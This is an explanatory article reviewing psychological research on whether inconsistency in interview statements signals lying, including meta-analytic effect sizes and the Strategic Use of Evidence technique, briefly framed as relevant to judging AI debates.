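# Inconsistency as a sign of lying: what research on investigative interviews shows, and what it implies for judges of AI debates

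## Kinds of inconsistency and how lie detection is measured

Deception detection is the branch of psychology that studies how liars differ from people who tell the truth, and how well others can tell them apart. Much of the research concerns investigative interviews, in which a police officer or another official questions a suspect or witness about a particular event. Lay people and legal professionals alike tend to take a contradiction as a sign of lying, and psychologists have been testing that belief for more than two decades. Their results are also relevant to AI debate, a procedure in which AI systems argue for competing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. When a debater contradicts itself under questioning, the judge, like a detective, has to decide how much that matters.

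### Four kinds of inconsistency

A within-statement inconsistency is a conflict between two things a person says in the same interview. Suppose someone steals a laptop from an office on a Tuesday evening, and a detective asks an employee, Martin, where he was between six and eight. Martin says he was in a café with his friend Ruth the whole time. They sat inside by the window and ate only soup, and his sister rang him during the meal. They left at eight, and he did not go back to the office. Ten minutes later, he says they left because the café was closing, and that it closes at half past seven. This conflicts with his earlier statement that they left at eight.

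The detective sees Martin again a week later. This time he says that he and Ruth ate only sandwiches, leaves out the sister's call, and adds that a waiter spilled a glass of water. Differences between accounts that the same person gives on separate occasions are called between-statement inconsistencies, and they come in three forms. The change from soup to sandwiches is a contradiction: the two details cannot both be true, so Martin must have said something false. The missing phone call is an omission. The spilled water is an addition, which the literature also calls a commission or a reminiscence. When accounts differ only by omissions and additions, both can be accurate, because people forget to mention some things and remember others later.

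The detective questions Ruth separately, and she recalls sitting outside on the terrace. Her account and Martin's show a within-group inconsistency, a difference between the accounts of people who claim to have shared an event. Finally, the detective checks the office door's log and finds that Martin's key card opened it at 6.40. This is a statement-evidence inconsistency, a conflict between what a person says and evidence that the investigator obtained independently of that person.

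Unlike the other comparisons, the door log can show the detective which claim is false. When Martin contradicts himself, at least one of his statements is wrong, but the detective cannot tell which from the words alone. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, make the point that at least one statement must be wrong when people give conflicting accounts on different occasions. The same is true of the window and the terrace. If the log is accurate and nobody had borrowed the card, Martin's claim that he stayed away from the office is false. Even then, he may have forgotten a two-minute trip to fetch an umbrella. Experiments are needed to measure how often each kind of inconsistency goes with lying and how often with ordinary forgetting.

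### The usual experiment

Researchers recruit participants, typically students, and randomly assign each one to a guilty or an innocent role. In one common version, the guilty participants commit a staged theft, called a mock crime, in which they go into a shop and steal a wallet from a briefcase. The innocent participants go into the same shop to look for a film, and move the briefcase while they search. They leave some of the same traces as the guilty participants, such as fingerprints on the briefcase, so that both groups have something to explain.

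The researchers then tell everyone that they are under suspicion and ask them to convince an interviewer of their innocence. The guilty participants have to lie, while the innocent ones can report what they did. Some studies add an incentive for convincing the interviewer. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 206 reports on how well people judge lies. In about two fifths of its samples, the speakers had some special motivation to succeed.

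The interview takes place between a few minutes and a week later. Coders then score the transcript or recording in one of two ways. Some rate the whole statement on a scale from inconsistent to consistent, comparing its parts with one another, or comparing the statement with a second one or with the evidence. Others count how many details the speaker repeats, contradicts, drops or adds.

In the last step, the researchers show the statements to observers, who judge whether each speaker is lying. In the median study that Bond and DePaulo collected, 41 people each judged 16 statements from 16 different speakers, and a statement lasted 52 seconds. The judges talked with the speaker in only 33 of the 384 samples. Most of what psychologists know about how accurately people detect lies therefore comes from observers who could not ask the speaker questions.

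In laboratory experiments, researchers know who lied because they assigned the roles. Psychologists call this knowledge ground truth, and it is the laboratory's great advantage. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, give an example of the problem without it. Supporters of Scientific Content Analysis, a method that many police forces use to look for signs of lying in written statements, often cite a study of real criminal suspects in which the method was right about 85% of the time. But nobody knew whether most of those suspects had actually lied, so the figure is unreliable. Laboratory experiments with known ground truth have found no evidence that the method works. As Vrij and colleagues point out, the experimental groups are also alike except that one is lying. A difference in their consistency is therefore hard to attribute to the speakers' age or the quality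 of the interview.

### Do liars differ, and does anyone notice?

An interview technique can fail for two reasons. Liars and truth tellers may respond to it in the same way, or they may respond differently but observers miss the difference or interpret it the wrong way round. To test a technique fully, researchers need both coded transcripts, to check whether the two groups differ, and observers' judgments, to check whether people notice the difference and use it.

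In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond set out two rival explanations for people's poor record at catching lies. Either people rely on the wrong cues (a cue is any observable feature of speech or behaviour that someone might use to judge honesty), or good cues are too scarce for anyone to do well. For a later meta-analysis, *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014), they gathered 144 samples in which researchers had used statistical equations to predict lying from two or more cues at once. They estimated that such equations would correctly classify about 68% of new statements, whereas people manage about 54%.

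Part of that gap arises because an analyst who fits an equation has many statements made under similar conditions and already knows which ones are lies, while an observer has neither advantage. The cues also ranged from the content of speech to tone of voice and visible behaviour, so the 68% does not measure inconsistency in particular. Still, the comparison shows that a finding about the groups does not carry over to the people judging them.

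### Counting right and wrong judgments

A judge's performance is measured with three percentages. Truth accuracy is the share of true statements that the judge calls true, and lie accuracy is the share of lies that the judge calls lies. Total accuracy is the average of the two. It equals the overall percentage of correct judgments when half of the statements are lies, as they were in 343 of the 384 samples that Bond and DePaulo analysed. Total accuracy should be reported with the other two percentages because it is 50% both for someone who flips a coin and for someone who believes everybody, whose truth accuracy is 100% and lie accuracy is zero.

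Across 292 samples of people without special training or technical aids, Bond and DePaulo found an average total accuracy of 53.98%. Sample averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but much of that spread came from small samples. Where they could calculate accuracy separately for truths and lies, it averaged 61% for truths and 48% for lies, because people believe somewhat more often than they doubt. Samples with higher accuracy on lies also tended to have lower accuracy on truths (a correlation of −.53). Bond and DePaulo concluded that studies differ mainly in how suspicious their judges are, and much less in how well those judges tell lies from truths. A technique that raises accuracy only on lies may therefore just make people more suspicious.

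### What a sign is worth

Researchers who rate consistency on a scale usually report an effect size, written *d*, or *g* when it is corrected for small samples. It is the difference between the average ratings of truth tellers and liars, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. For example, if truth tellers average 5.0 on a seven-point scale, liars average 4.5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the effect size is 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative value here would mean that the liars were more consistent.

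Researchers who count inconsistencies can instead report a diagnostic value, which is how many times more often a sign appears in the group it is supposed to mark than in the other group. If 30% of liars contradict themselves and 15% of truth tellers do, a contradiction has a diagnostic value of 2 as a sign of lying. A sign with a value of 1 is worthless, and a value below 1 means the sign is more common in the other group. The absence of a contradiction also has a diagnostic value, as a sign of honesty. In this example, 85% of truth tellers and 70% of liars don't contradict themselves, so the value is 85/70, or about 1.2, which makes the absence of a contradiction weaker evidence of honesty than a contradiction is of lying.

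Bayes' rule shows how far such a sign should move a judge:

posterior odds = prior odds × diagnostic value

The prior odds are the odds that the speaker is lying before the sign appears, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If one speaker in five is a liar, the prior odds are 1 to 4. A contradiction with a diagnostic value of 2 doubles them to 2 to 4, a probability of one third. For example, among 100 speakers, 6 of the 20 liars and 12 of the 80 truth tellers might contradict themselves, so 6 of the 18 speakers who do, or one third, are liars. The contradiction makes lying more likely, but the speaker is still probably honest. If half of the speakers were liars, the same contradiction would raise the probability to two thirds.

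An untrained observer's opinion can also be treated as a sign of lying. In Bond and DePaulo's figures, observers judged about 48% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, so a verdict of "lie" has a diagnostic value of only about 1.2.

### From a group difference to one speaker

A difference between groups can be real and still say little about the person in the chair. Suppose that a judge sees one score per speaker, say a consistency rating, and calls everyone below some cut-off a liar. Suppose also that the scores of liars and of truth tellers form two bell-shaped curves of the same width, whose peaks lie *g* standard deviations apart. If the two groups are equally large, the best cut-off lies midway between the peaks, at a distance of *g*/2 from each. The share of each group that falls on its own side of the cut-off is then

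best achievable accuracy = Φ(*g*/2)

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations above its average. Hartwig and Bond used this formula for their estimate of 68%, which corresponds to an effect size of .93. Other values follow in the same way:

| Effect size | Best achievable accuracy on a single speaker |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 66% |
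| 1.0 | 69% |
| 2.0 | 84% |

Thus, even if a cue has an effect that psychologists call large, someone who uses it perfectly will misjudge about one speaker in three. Accuracy of 90% would require an effect size of nearly 2.6. Statistical significance does not indicate how accurate a cue is, because with enough participants even a tiny difference between liars and truth-tellers becomes significant.

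Bond and DePaulo made the equivalent calculation for human judgment. On average, true statements looked .24 standard deviations more honest to observers than lies did, which would let observers judge at most 54.79% of statements correctly. Bond and DePaulo also report an "accuracy *d*" of about .40, but that figure is calculated by dividing by the variation among judges, so it does not belong in the formula.

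A judge who minds one error more than the other can move the cut-off to make that error rarer, but the other then becomes more common. Brennen and Magnussen cite figures for Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a method in which experts check a statement against 19 features thought to mark a genuine memory. Even on a favourable estimate of the method's effect size, a cut-off that catches 95% of lies also misclassifies 75% of true statements. One that misclassifies only 1% of true statements catches fewer than 9% of lies. Moving from the first cut-off to the second raises the diagnostic value of a failing score from about 1.3 to nearly 9 with no change in effect size, but most lies then pass.

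The formula assumes normal distributions, equal variances, and equal numbers of liars and truth tellers. Counts of contradictions can violate the assumption of normality, because in some experiments almost no speaker produces any. An unusually uniform group of truth tellers makes the variances unequal and can inflate the effect size by shrinking the standard deviation. When the numbers of liars and truth tellers are unequal, high accuracy may not reflect any ability to tell them apart. If 95 of 100 speakers are lying, a judge who calls every speaker a liar is right 95% of the time.

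## Why ordinary interviews show little difference between liars and truth tellers

*Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* reports that potential jurors ranked a conflict with an earlier statement first among the things that make testimony seem inaccurate. In 1999, the psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed that honest people may change their stories at least as often as liars do. According to their repeat-versus-reconstruct hypothesis, liars repeat a prepared story, whereas truth tellers rebuild theirs from memory each time they tell it.

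### Why liars repeat and truth tellers reconstruct

A liar who expects questions has good reason to settle on a story beforehand and keep to it. Granhag and Strömwall cite the sixteenth-century essayist Montaigne, who argued that a liar should have a good memory. Hartwig and colleagues found in 2007 that liars were more likely than truth tellers to enter an interview with a strategy, and that sticking to their story was among the liars' most common strategies. Saul Kassin, a psychologist who studies false confessions, gives two reasons why truth tellers prepare less. Innocent people tend to assume that the world is just and does not convict the innocent, and they overestimate how easily an interviewer can see that they are honest.

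The other half of the hypothesis concerns memory. People piece an event together from whatever comes to mind, which depends on cues such as the wording of the question, the place, their mood and the details they have just mentioned. *A case study of witness consistency and memory recovery* (2016) describes how repeated attempts at recall gradually bring back more of the circumstances in which a person first experienced the event, which prompts further details. A person may also fail to recall something they mentioned in the last interview if the cues have changed.

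Martin's alibi was a meal in a café. In his second interview he added the waiter who spilled the water and left out his sister's call, which is unsurprising if he really was there. If he made the meal up, he would do better to memorise a short account and repeat it unchanged. The hypothesis therefore predicts that liars will repeat at least as large a share of their details as truth tellers, and will drop and add fewer.

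The hypothesis makes a similar prediction about accomplices. Two liars can agree on one version of a meal that never happened, while two people who really ate together noticed different things and choose different things to mention. Contradictions are harder to predict, because a rehearsed story should contain few of them, but truth tellers don't often contradict themselves either. The hypothesis applies only to questions the liar has prepared for, which is why some interviewers ask questions that are hard to prepare for.

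### How much honest accounts change

Gilbert and Fisher (2006), in *The effects of varied retrieval cues on reminiscence in eyewitness memory*, measured how much truthful accounts change when people repeat them. They showed 168 psychology students a three-minute video of a staged robbery and asked them to write down everything they could remember, then asked them to do it again 48 hours later. Some students received the same instructions both times. Others were asked to recall the event in a different way, such as in reverse order or from the robber's point of view instead of the police officer's.

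On the second occasion, 98% of the students reported at least two details that they had not mentioned before, and those whose instructions had changed added more than the others. As Gilbert and Fisher point out, a new detail is therefore no reason in itself to suspect that somebody has tampered with a witness's memory. Because they had the video, they could also check which details were right. Dianiska and Meissner (2023), in *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, report the accuracy figures:

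| Kind of detail | Average number per person | Share that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated in both accounts | 20.4 | 95% |
| Omitted from the second account | 9.2 | 93% |
| Added in the second account | 8.4 | 87% |
| Contradictory | few | 49% |

Almost half of the details a typical student reported appeared in only one of the two accounts. Omitted details were nearly as accurate as repeated ones. Added details were less accurate, but 87% were still correct, compared with 95% of repeated ones. Contradictory details were much less accurate, as one would expect, since at most half can be right when both conflicting details are counted.

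Gilbert and Fisher found no significant correlation between the number of details a student added late and the overall accuracy of the student's testimony. Lawyers sometimes argue that a witness who makes such additions must be unreliable in general, and judges may give jurors similar warnings. In a later experiment, however, students looked at 60 drawings of simple objects and then repeatedly listed what they had seen. Those whose lists changed most were less accurate overall, even on the objects they named every time. An unusually changeable account may therefore indicate a weak memory or a willingness to guess.

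None of the participants in these experiments was trying to deceive anyone, so the results cannot show how often liars omit or add details. They do show that omissions and additions are normal in honest accounts and that contradictions are rare. CREST's *When does inconsistency matter?*, a guide for interviewers from a British research centre on security threats, likewise says that some inconsistencies arise naturally from how people remember, and that only certain types make a memory error more likely.

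### Interviewing the same person more than once

Granhag and Strömwall tested their hypothesis in an experiment published in 2002. Participants watched a staged violent incident and gave three interviews over 11 days. Half told the truth, and half lied to protect the attackers. The researchers compared each person's three statements on four topics that would matter to the police, such as what had triggered the conflict. No one contradicted themselves outright. Liars and truth tellers repeated and dropped similar proportions of their details. However, the liars added more new details in the later interviews, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

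Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson obtained a different result a year later. Half of their pairs of participants had lunch together, and the other half only claimed to have done so. The researchers interviewed everyone twice and found three contradictions in all the statements, too few to analyse. Repetitions and omissions again did not distinguish liars from truth tellers, but this time the truth tellers added more. Preparation may explain the difference. The truth tellers in the 2002 experiment had plenty of time to prepare their accounts, whereas those who had been to lunch had none, so the lunch group probably had more left to reconstruct when they told the story again.

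Granhag and colleagues also asked 120 other people to rate how consistent the lunch statements were, from 1 to 10. The liars' statements received slightly higher ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. A reader could therefore have learned almost nothing about who was lying from an overall impression of consistency.

In 2005, Strömwall and Granhag interviewed 11-year-olds twice, a week apart, about a magic show. Some of the children had seen the show, and the others had only imagined it. The children who had seen it dropped and added more details between interviews and repeated slightly fewer, so the imagined accounts were more consistent. This result is the clearest support for the hypothesis among the experiments with repeated interviews, although a child who describes an imagined show at an adult's request is not quite lying in the usual sense.

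These participants were all describing the past, but in another experiment 60 people described what they were about to do. Truth tellers stated their real intentions, and liars gave a cover story to hide a criminal plan. People describing a plan have no event to look back on, so the argument about reconstructing an experience applies to them less directly. Even so, over three interviews each, the truth tellers and liars were strikingly similar in how much they repeated, dropped and added.

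Dianiska and Meissner found some evidence of a difference. Students went on a scavenger hunt in two areas of a university campus. In an interview straight afterwards, they told the truth about one area and lied about a third area they had not visited. They had five or six minutes to prepare the lie, and the most convincing student would win $25. A week later, 70 students told both stories again. They repeated an average of 19.6 details from the true story and 16.9 from the false one, a statistically significant difference. The numbers of omissions and additions were about the same for both stories.

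The true stories were also longer, which gave the students more details to repeat, and this may account for much of the gap. The interviewer's questioning method affected omissions more than lying did. Students who had answered follow-up questions in the first interview left out far more details a week later than students who had gone through the events in reverse order. Dianiska and Meissner suggest that the follow-up questions drew out trivial observations, such as how loud a building was, that people then forgot to mention. A detective who compares two statements should therefore check how much each interviewer pressed for detail before treating missing details as a sign of lying.

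### Pairs who tell the same story

In an unpublished 1994 study, Wagenaar and Dalderop made the first comparison of accounts from different people. Six pairs of participants visited a zoo, and six other pairs invented a visit. The researchers then interviewed everyone separately. Consistent details were twice as common in the false accounts as in the true ones, which gives consistency a diagnostic value of 0.5 as a sign of honesty. With only 12 pairs, this figure is very uncertain, but in the 2003 lunch experiment, too, the lying pairs' statements had more themes in common than those of the pairs who had really eaten together.

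In two studies of pairs of children, however, truth tellers were more consistent than liars. Strömwall and Granhag (2007) studied 12- and 13-year-olds. Half of them had met an unknown man in pairs, and the other half had imagined such a meeting and discussed it. Vredeveldt and Wagenaar (2013) found the same result with children aged eight to ten, and consistency had a diagnostic value of 2.0 as a sign of honesty.

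The most likely explanation is that telling a joint lie takes social skills that children are still developing. Children are less aware than adults of what other people know and believe, so they may not realise that an interviewer will compare their stories. They are also less able to control what they say and to work out a consistent story with a partner. A child who invents an account alone faces fewer of these problems, which may be why the 11-year-olds who described an imagined magic show were so consistent. If this explanation is right, the hypothesis holds only for liars who can coordinate, and how well they coordinate will depend on their age and how long they have had to prepare.

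### Experiments in which liars were much less consistent

Walczyk and colleagues found large differences within single sessions. In 2009, they asked people about their personal details and recent activities, telling some to lie and others to tell the truth. They compared the groups' odds of consistency, which are the number of consistent answers divided by the number of inconsistent ones. In the first experiment, the odds for truth tellers were nearly seven times as high as for liars. In the second, they were ten times as high as for unrehearsed liars and eight times as high as for rehearsed ones. A 2012 study, in which people answered questions about events they had watched on video, found ratios of nearly eight and 6.5. Rehearsal made liars only slightly more consistent.

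Odds ratios of this size make liars sound easier to catch than they are. Suppose that truth tellers are consistent on 96% of questions and liars on 75%. The odds of a consistent answer are then 24 to 1 for truth tellers and 3 to 1 for liars, which gives an odds ratio of eight. Liars are about 6 times as likely as truth tellers to give an inconsistent answer (25% versus 4%), but truth tellers are only about 1.3 times as likely as liars to give a consistent one. A consistent answer is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and most of the liars' answers are consistent.

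The design of the experiments probably explains much of the contrast with the lunch and zoo studies. Walczyk and colleagues automated the questioning, so participants answered a series of separate questions without talking to an interviewer. A liar must then keep inventing answers that fit one another. In a police-style interview, liars can usually tell one short story in their own words and leave out whatever might cause trouble.

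In-person interviews gave much weaker results unless the interviewer did something to make lying harder. Granhag and colleagues accused participants of stealing a book from a shop and told some of them about the evidence at the outset. Among those who were told, the liars' statements were about as internally consistent as the truth tellers'. In a similar experiment with groups of three suspects, guilty and innocent participants who heard the evidence first all received the highest possible ratings for consistency, so the ratings could not help a judge tell them apart.

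By 2014, psychologists could compare diagnostic values across studies. As a sign of honesty, consistency had values ranging from 0.5 in the zoo study to 2.0 among the pairs of eight- to ten-year-olds. Even a value of 2.0 would raise the probability that a speaker is honest only from one half to two thirds. Inconsistency had higher values as a sign of lying in a few studies, between 4.0 and 8.4, but these came from Walczyk's automated sessions and from an experiment in which people had to describe a route in reverse order. By comparison, an eyewitness's identification of a suspect in a properly run procedure has a diagnostic value of around 15.

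In most ordinary face-to-face interviews, adult liars were at least as consistent as truth tellers, whether researchers looked within a statement, between statements or between people. The same studies offered no real support for the popular belief that a consistent suspect is honest.

### Four meta-analyses

A later preprint (a paper released before peer review), *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, pools a larger set of 257 effect sizes from 52 studies, with about 4,370 participants. It contains a separate meta-analysis for each kind of inconsistency. A positive *g* means that liars were less consistent than truth tellers. The last column gives Φ(*g*/2).

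| Kind of inconsistency | *g* | *p* | Bayes factor | Best achievable accuracy on a single speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-statement | 0.22 | .026 | 1.90 for a difference | 54% |
| Between-statement | 0.05 | .570 | 9.69 for no difference | 51% |
| Within-group | 0.39 | .242 | 1.43 for no difference | 58% |
| Statement-evidence | 1.38 | < .001 | effectively infinite, for a difference | 75% |

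The *p*-value is the probability of finding an effect at least this large if liars and truth tellers do not differ. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the *p*-value is below .05. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another, so it works the same way as a diagnostic value.

The difference between liars and truth tellers in within-statement inconsistency was statistically significant (*p* = .026), but the Bayes factor was 1.90. A reader who started out 50% confident that there is a difference would end up only about 66% confident. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* calls the effect small and fragile, and attributes it mainly to contradictions, which are rare.

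The evidence is much firmer for between-statement inconsistency, which is what lawyers look for when they confront a witness with an earlier statement. The Bayes factor of 9.69 is evidence that liars and truth tellers do not differ on this measure, and would raise a reader's confidence in that conclusion from 50% to about 91%. The lack of a significant difference would not usually be enough to show this, because the studies may have been too small to detect one.

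The average effect is larger for inconsistency between members of a group than for inconsistency within a single statement, but the data fit a real difference about as well as no difference. In the earlier experiments, lying adults agreed with each other more than truthful adults did, while lying children agreed less than truthful children, so an average over these results is a poor guide to either group. A judge with two suspects would learn more from their ages and whether they had a chance to confer than from a figure of 58%.

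Statement-evidence inconsistency is the exception, because liars who do not know what investigators have found may deny something the evidence establishes. The difference between liars and truth tellers is greatest when the interviewer discloses the evidence late or gradually. Even so, a judge with 75% accuracy would misjudge one speaker in four.

The formula fits badly when contradictions are so rare that nearly everyone has a score of zero. If the judge can see only whether a speaker has contradicted themselves, the best achievable accuracy is

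50% + (share of liars who do − share of truth tellers who do)/2

provided that contradictions are more common among the liars. Suppose that 5% of liars and 1% of truth tellers contradict themselves. Accuracy across all speakers is then 52%, because the judge has to guess about almost all of them. Yet a contradiction has a diagnostic value of 5, and among speakers who produce one, about 83% are liars. A sign can thus be almost useless for judging people in general and still be informative on the few occasions when it appears. The figure of 54% should not lead a judge to ignore an outright contradiction, but it gives no licence to trust the many speakers who never produce one.

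### Weak cues and small studies

Like inconsistency, many other cues are poor guides to lying. *Cues to Deception* (2003), by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, examined 158 cues, from fidgeting to the amount of detail in a story. Many had only a weak link to lying, or none. Among the cues that they could estimate precisely, the median effect size was about 0.10, regardless of direction. By the same formula, a judge who made perfect use of such a cue would be right about 52% of the time. Compared with that median, the effect of 0.22 for contradictions within a statement is unremarkable, but the effect of 1.38 for contradictions of the evidence is exceptional.

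The true effects may be smaller still. Timothy Luke argued in *Lessons from Pinocchio* (2019) that publication bias, small samples and small numbers of studies have made many cues look stronger than they are. Publication bias occurs when researchers are more likely to submit significant results and journals are more likely to print them. Luke's computer simulations showed that a literature produced in this way can contain impressive effects even if the cues are worthless, and that readers then cannot tell which findings are real.

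The 52 studies in the four meta-analyses averaged about 84 participants. In a study with 42 liars and 42 truth tellers, a difference must reach about 0.43 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.22, a study of that size has only about one chance in six of detecting it, and when it does, the measured effect will be about twice the true one or more. If only the significant studies are published, their average effect will be far too high.

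This is another reason to doubt the small within-statement effect. The result for repeated interviews is less vulnerable to selective publication, which tends to create differences where there are none. But Granhag and Strömwall's hypothesis gave researchers a reason to welcome results in which liars were more consistent, and a bias towards such results could have cancelled out a small difference in the other direction.

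The large effect for statement-evidence inconsistency also calls for some caution. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) likewise found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often than innocent ones, but it also found signs of small-study effects (smaller studies reporting larger differences). It urges considerable caution about the size of some of its estimates. If the true effect were half of 1.38, the best achievable accuracy would fall from 75% to about 63%, still higher than the estimate for any of the other three kinds of inconsistency.

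## How strategic use of evidence draws out contradictions

Liars contradict the evidence mainly when they do not know what the interviewer has found. In the Strategic Use of Evidence (SUE) technique, the interviewer therefore asks about matters the evidence covers before disclosing it, so a liar has to answer without knowing which lies the evidence would contradict. Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and their colleagues at the University of Gothenburg developed the technique and published the first test of it in 2005.

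### What suspects choose to hide

A thief knows that certain facts would count against him, such as having been in the building. Whether he admits them depends on what he thinks the interviewer already knows. If he believes that nobody saw him, denying he was there seems safer than admitting it. If he suspects that a camera recorded him, a denial could expose him, so he does better to admit that he was there and give a harmless reason. *Interviewing Suspects in Denial* (May, Granhag and Tekin, 2017) describes the guilty suspect as reasoning that there is no point in withholding what the interviewer already knows.

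Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Interrogation*, distinguish two ways of hiding a fact: avoidance, which means leaving it out or staying vague, and denial, which means saying it is false. Open questions encourage avoidance because the suspect can choose what to mention. A specific question, such as whether he went back to the office, makes avoidance harder and pushes him to admit or deny the fact.

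Innocent suspects have the opposite worry, that the interviewer will fail to learn what really happened, so they tend to volunteer information. In a 2004 experiment by Saul Kassin and Rebecca Norwick, innocent suspects were more likely than guilty ones to give up their right to silence, and often explained that they had nothing to hide. Innocent suspects do not know what evidence the interviewer holds either, but this matters less to them because an accurate account should fit whatever turns up.

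One experiment measured avoidance directly. Guilty participants collected a package that supposedly contained materials for a bomb and delivered it to another room, while innocent participants did much the same with a book. Each of the 86 participants left nine pieces of evidence, such as entry records and fingerprints on a box. When an interviewer asked them to describe in their own words what they had done, the guilty participants left out more of the facts behind this evidence than the innocent ones did (*d* = 1.14), even though about a third of all participants had already heard what the evidence was.

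An omission is still weak grounds for an accusation. The honest students in Gilbert and Fisher's experiment each dropped about nine details between their first and second accounts, and a suspect can always say that an omitted detail seemed unimportant. The interviewer therefore needs to ask further questions that lead the suspect to make claims the evidence could contradict.

### Planning the interview

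An interviewer who uses SUE starts by assessing each piece of evidence and listing the innocent explanations for it. In *Interviewing suspects with the Strategic Use of Evidence (SUE) technique*, Tekin (2022) gives the example of a man filmed rushing out of a building soon after a murder there. He says he had come to see a friend, got no answer at the door, and ran to catch a bus. The footage is strong evidence that he was in the building, but it does not show what he did there. SUE is meant for this kind of evidence. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues point out that if the evidence proved the crime, the interviewer would not need the technique to establish that the suspect was lying.

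In another version of the stolen laptop case, the detective has not yet spoken to Martin. She has a door log showing that his key card opened the office at 6.40 on Tuesday evening, and she has his fingerprints from the drawer where his colleague Elena kept the laptop. Someone else may have used the card, or Martin may have gone in for a harmless reason, such as fetching his umbrella. He may have touched the drawer on another day, or opened it that evening to look for a phone charger.

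The detective then asks Martin for a free account of his evening and does not interrupt. Next, she asks specific questions to rule out some of the explanations on her list. She asks where he keeps the card and whether he has ever lent it to anyone, to find out whether someone else could have used it. She also asks whose desks he uses and when he last used Elena's, to find out whether the fingerprints could be old. She moves gradually from general questions to specific ones, which researchers call a funnel, and mixes the questions about the card and the desks with others about the meal and the journey home so that they do not reveal the evidence.

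She does not suggest the umbrella or the charger. If Martin really went back for his umbrella, he can say so himself, and his answer will mean more if she has not prompted it. She discloses the evidence and asks him to explain it only after he has committed himself on all these points.

### The same interview with a guilty and an innocent suspect

Suppose Martin stole the laptop. In his free account, he says he left work at half past five, ate with Ruth at the café until eight and went home. He does not mention going back to the office. When the detective asks whether he left the café at any point or went back to work, he says no to both. He says he keeps his card in his wallet and has never lent it to anyone. He also says he works at the other end of the room from Elena and has never used her desk.

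The detective now tells him about the door log. Martin says he has just remembered going back for his umbrella. She tells him about the fingerprints, and he says he also looked for a charger. Both explanations are possible, but he gave them only after denying the facts they explain. He had also ruled out the easiest alternatives by telling her that nobody borrowed the card and that he never used the desk.

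Now suppose Martin is innocent and did go back for his umbrella. He mentions it in his free account because it was part of his evening. He leaves out looking for a charger, which seemed too trivial, but when the detective asks about Elena's desk, he says he looked for one in her drawer on Tuesday. The log and the fingerprints then fit what he has already said. He has told the detective two facts that a thief would have had good reason to hide, though this does not prove he is innocent. She can also ask Ruth whether he left the table at about half past six.

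If the detective had begun by disclosing the log and the fingerprints, both versions of Martin could have said that he went back for his umbrella and looked for a charger. The guilty Martin would have had no reason to deny being there. The innocent Martin could no longer have volunteered the facts, because he would only be agreeing with what she had just told him. Interviewers can avoid this by holding evidence back at first, since they can still disclose it later but can't undo a disclosure.

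Suppose, using invented figures, that before the detective discloses the log, 70% of guilty suspects in Martin's position would deny going back to the office, as would 10% of innocent ones, because they had forgotten or were afraid. A denial would then be seven times as likely from a guilty suspect as from an innocent one, and an admission would be three times as likely from an innocent suspect as from a guilty one (90% against 30%). If she discloses the log first, perhaps 5% of each group will deny going back, and the suspect's answer will no longer help her tell whether he is guilty.

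Early disclosure can also make the account less reliable. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025), a briefing for police trainers, warns that interviewers who try to overwhelm people with evidence at the start often get unreliable statements and make it easier for liars to lie convincingly.

### Disclosing one piece of evidence in steps

The detective can also choose how to describe a piece of evidence when she discloses it. Granhag set out the options in the Evidence Framing Matrix, which varies how strong the source sounds and how precise the information is. For the door log, the matrix might look like this:

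| | Low precision | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak source** | We have information that you were near your office on Tuesday evening. | We have information that you entered your office at 6.40 on Tuesday evening. |
| **Strong source** | The building's electronic records show that you were there on Tuesday evening. | The door log shows that your card opened your office at 6.40 on Tuesday evening. |

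The interviewer starts with the vaguest wording of the evidence, which has a weak source and low precision, and works towards the most exact, which has a strong source and high precision. She lets the suspect respond after each step.

The guilty Martin has already said he did not go back to the office. When the detective says she has information that he was near it, he remembers walking past on his way to the café. When she mentions the building's records, he says he sheltered from the rain in the lobby. Then she tells him what the door log shows, and he says he went upstairs for his umbrella. Each answer accounts for what he has just heard but conflicts with his previous answer. The innocent Martin mentioned the umbrella at the start, so he has nothing to revise.

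Disclosing evidence in steps therefore produces inconsistencies within a suspect's statement as well as between the statement and the evidence. Vrij and colleagues explain that a liar who begins to suspect that the interviewer has evidence tends to change his story and offer an innocent explanation. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* gives the example of a suspect who at first does not mention a shopping mall where a robbery took place. When he realises that a camera may have filmed him, he admits to being in the mall but not in the shop.

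In ordinary interviews, contradictions within a statement are rare and only slightly help to distinguish liars from truth tellers. Here the interviewer provokes them by showing the suspect that his first story doesn't fit the evidence. She can use a single piece of evidence several times. A reader of the transcript can then see Martin's story change without checking the log, although the detective needed the log to make it change. An honest man who had forgotten the errand might also revise his story, but he would have less reason to do so three times.

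### Experiments on when and how to disclose

In the first test of the technique, Hartwig and colleagues (2005) used the staged wallet theft, had three pieces of evidence and interviewed the participants a week later. Liars and truth tellers were equally consistent with the evidence when the interviewers disclosed it early, but liars were significantly less consistent than truth tellers when the interviewers disclosed it late.

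Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012. Liars' statements were less consistent with the evidence than truth tellers' statements whether the interviewer disclosed it early or late, but the gap was larger when the interviewer waited. Early disclosure therefore does not always remove the difference. Some guilty suspects deny facts even after learning of the evidence, perhaps because they misjudge how convincing it is.

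SUE gives a judge a better sign of lying only if it leads liars into contradictions more often than truth tellers. In 2006, Hartwig and colleagues trained 41 police trainees to use SUE and compared them with 41 untrained trainees. Liars contradicted the evidence more when a trained interviewer questioned them, but truth tellers' consistency did not differ significantly between the two groups of interviewers. The trained interviewers also judged more accurately who was lying.

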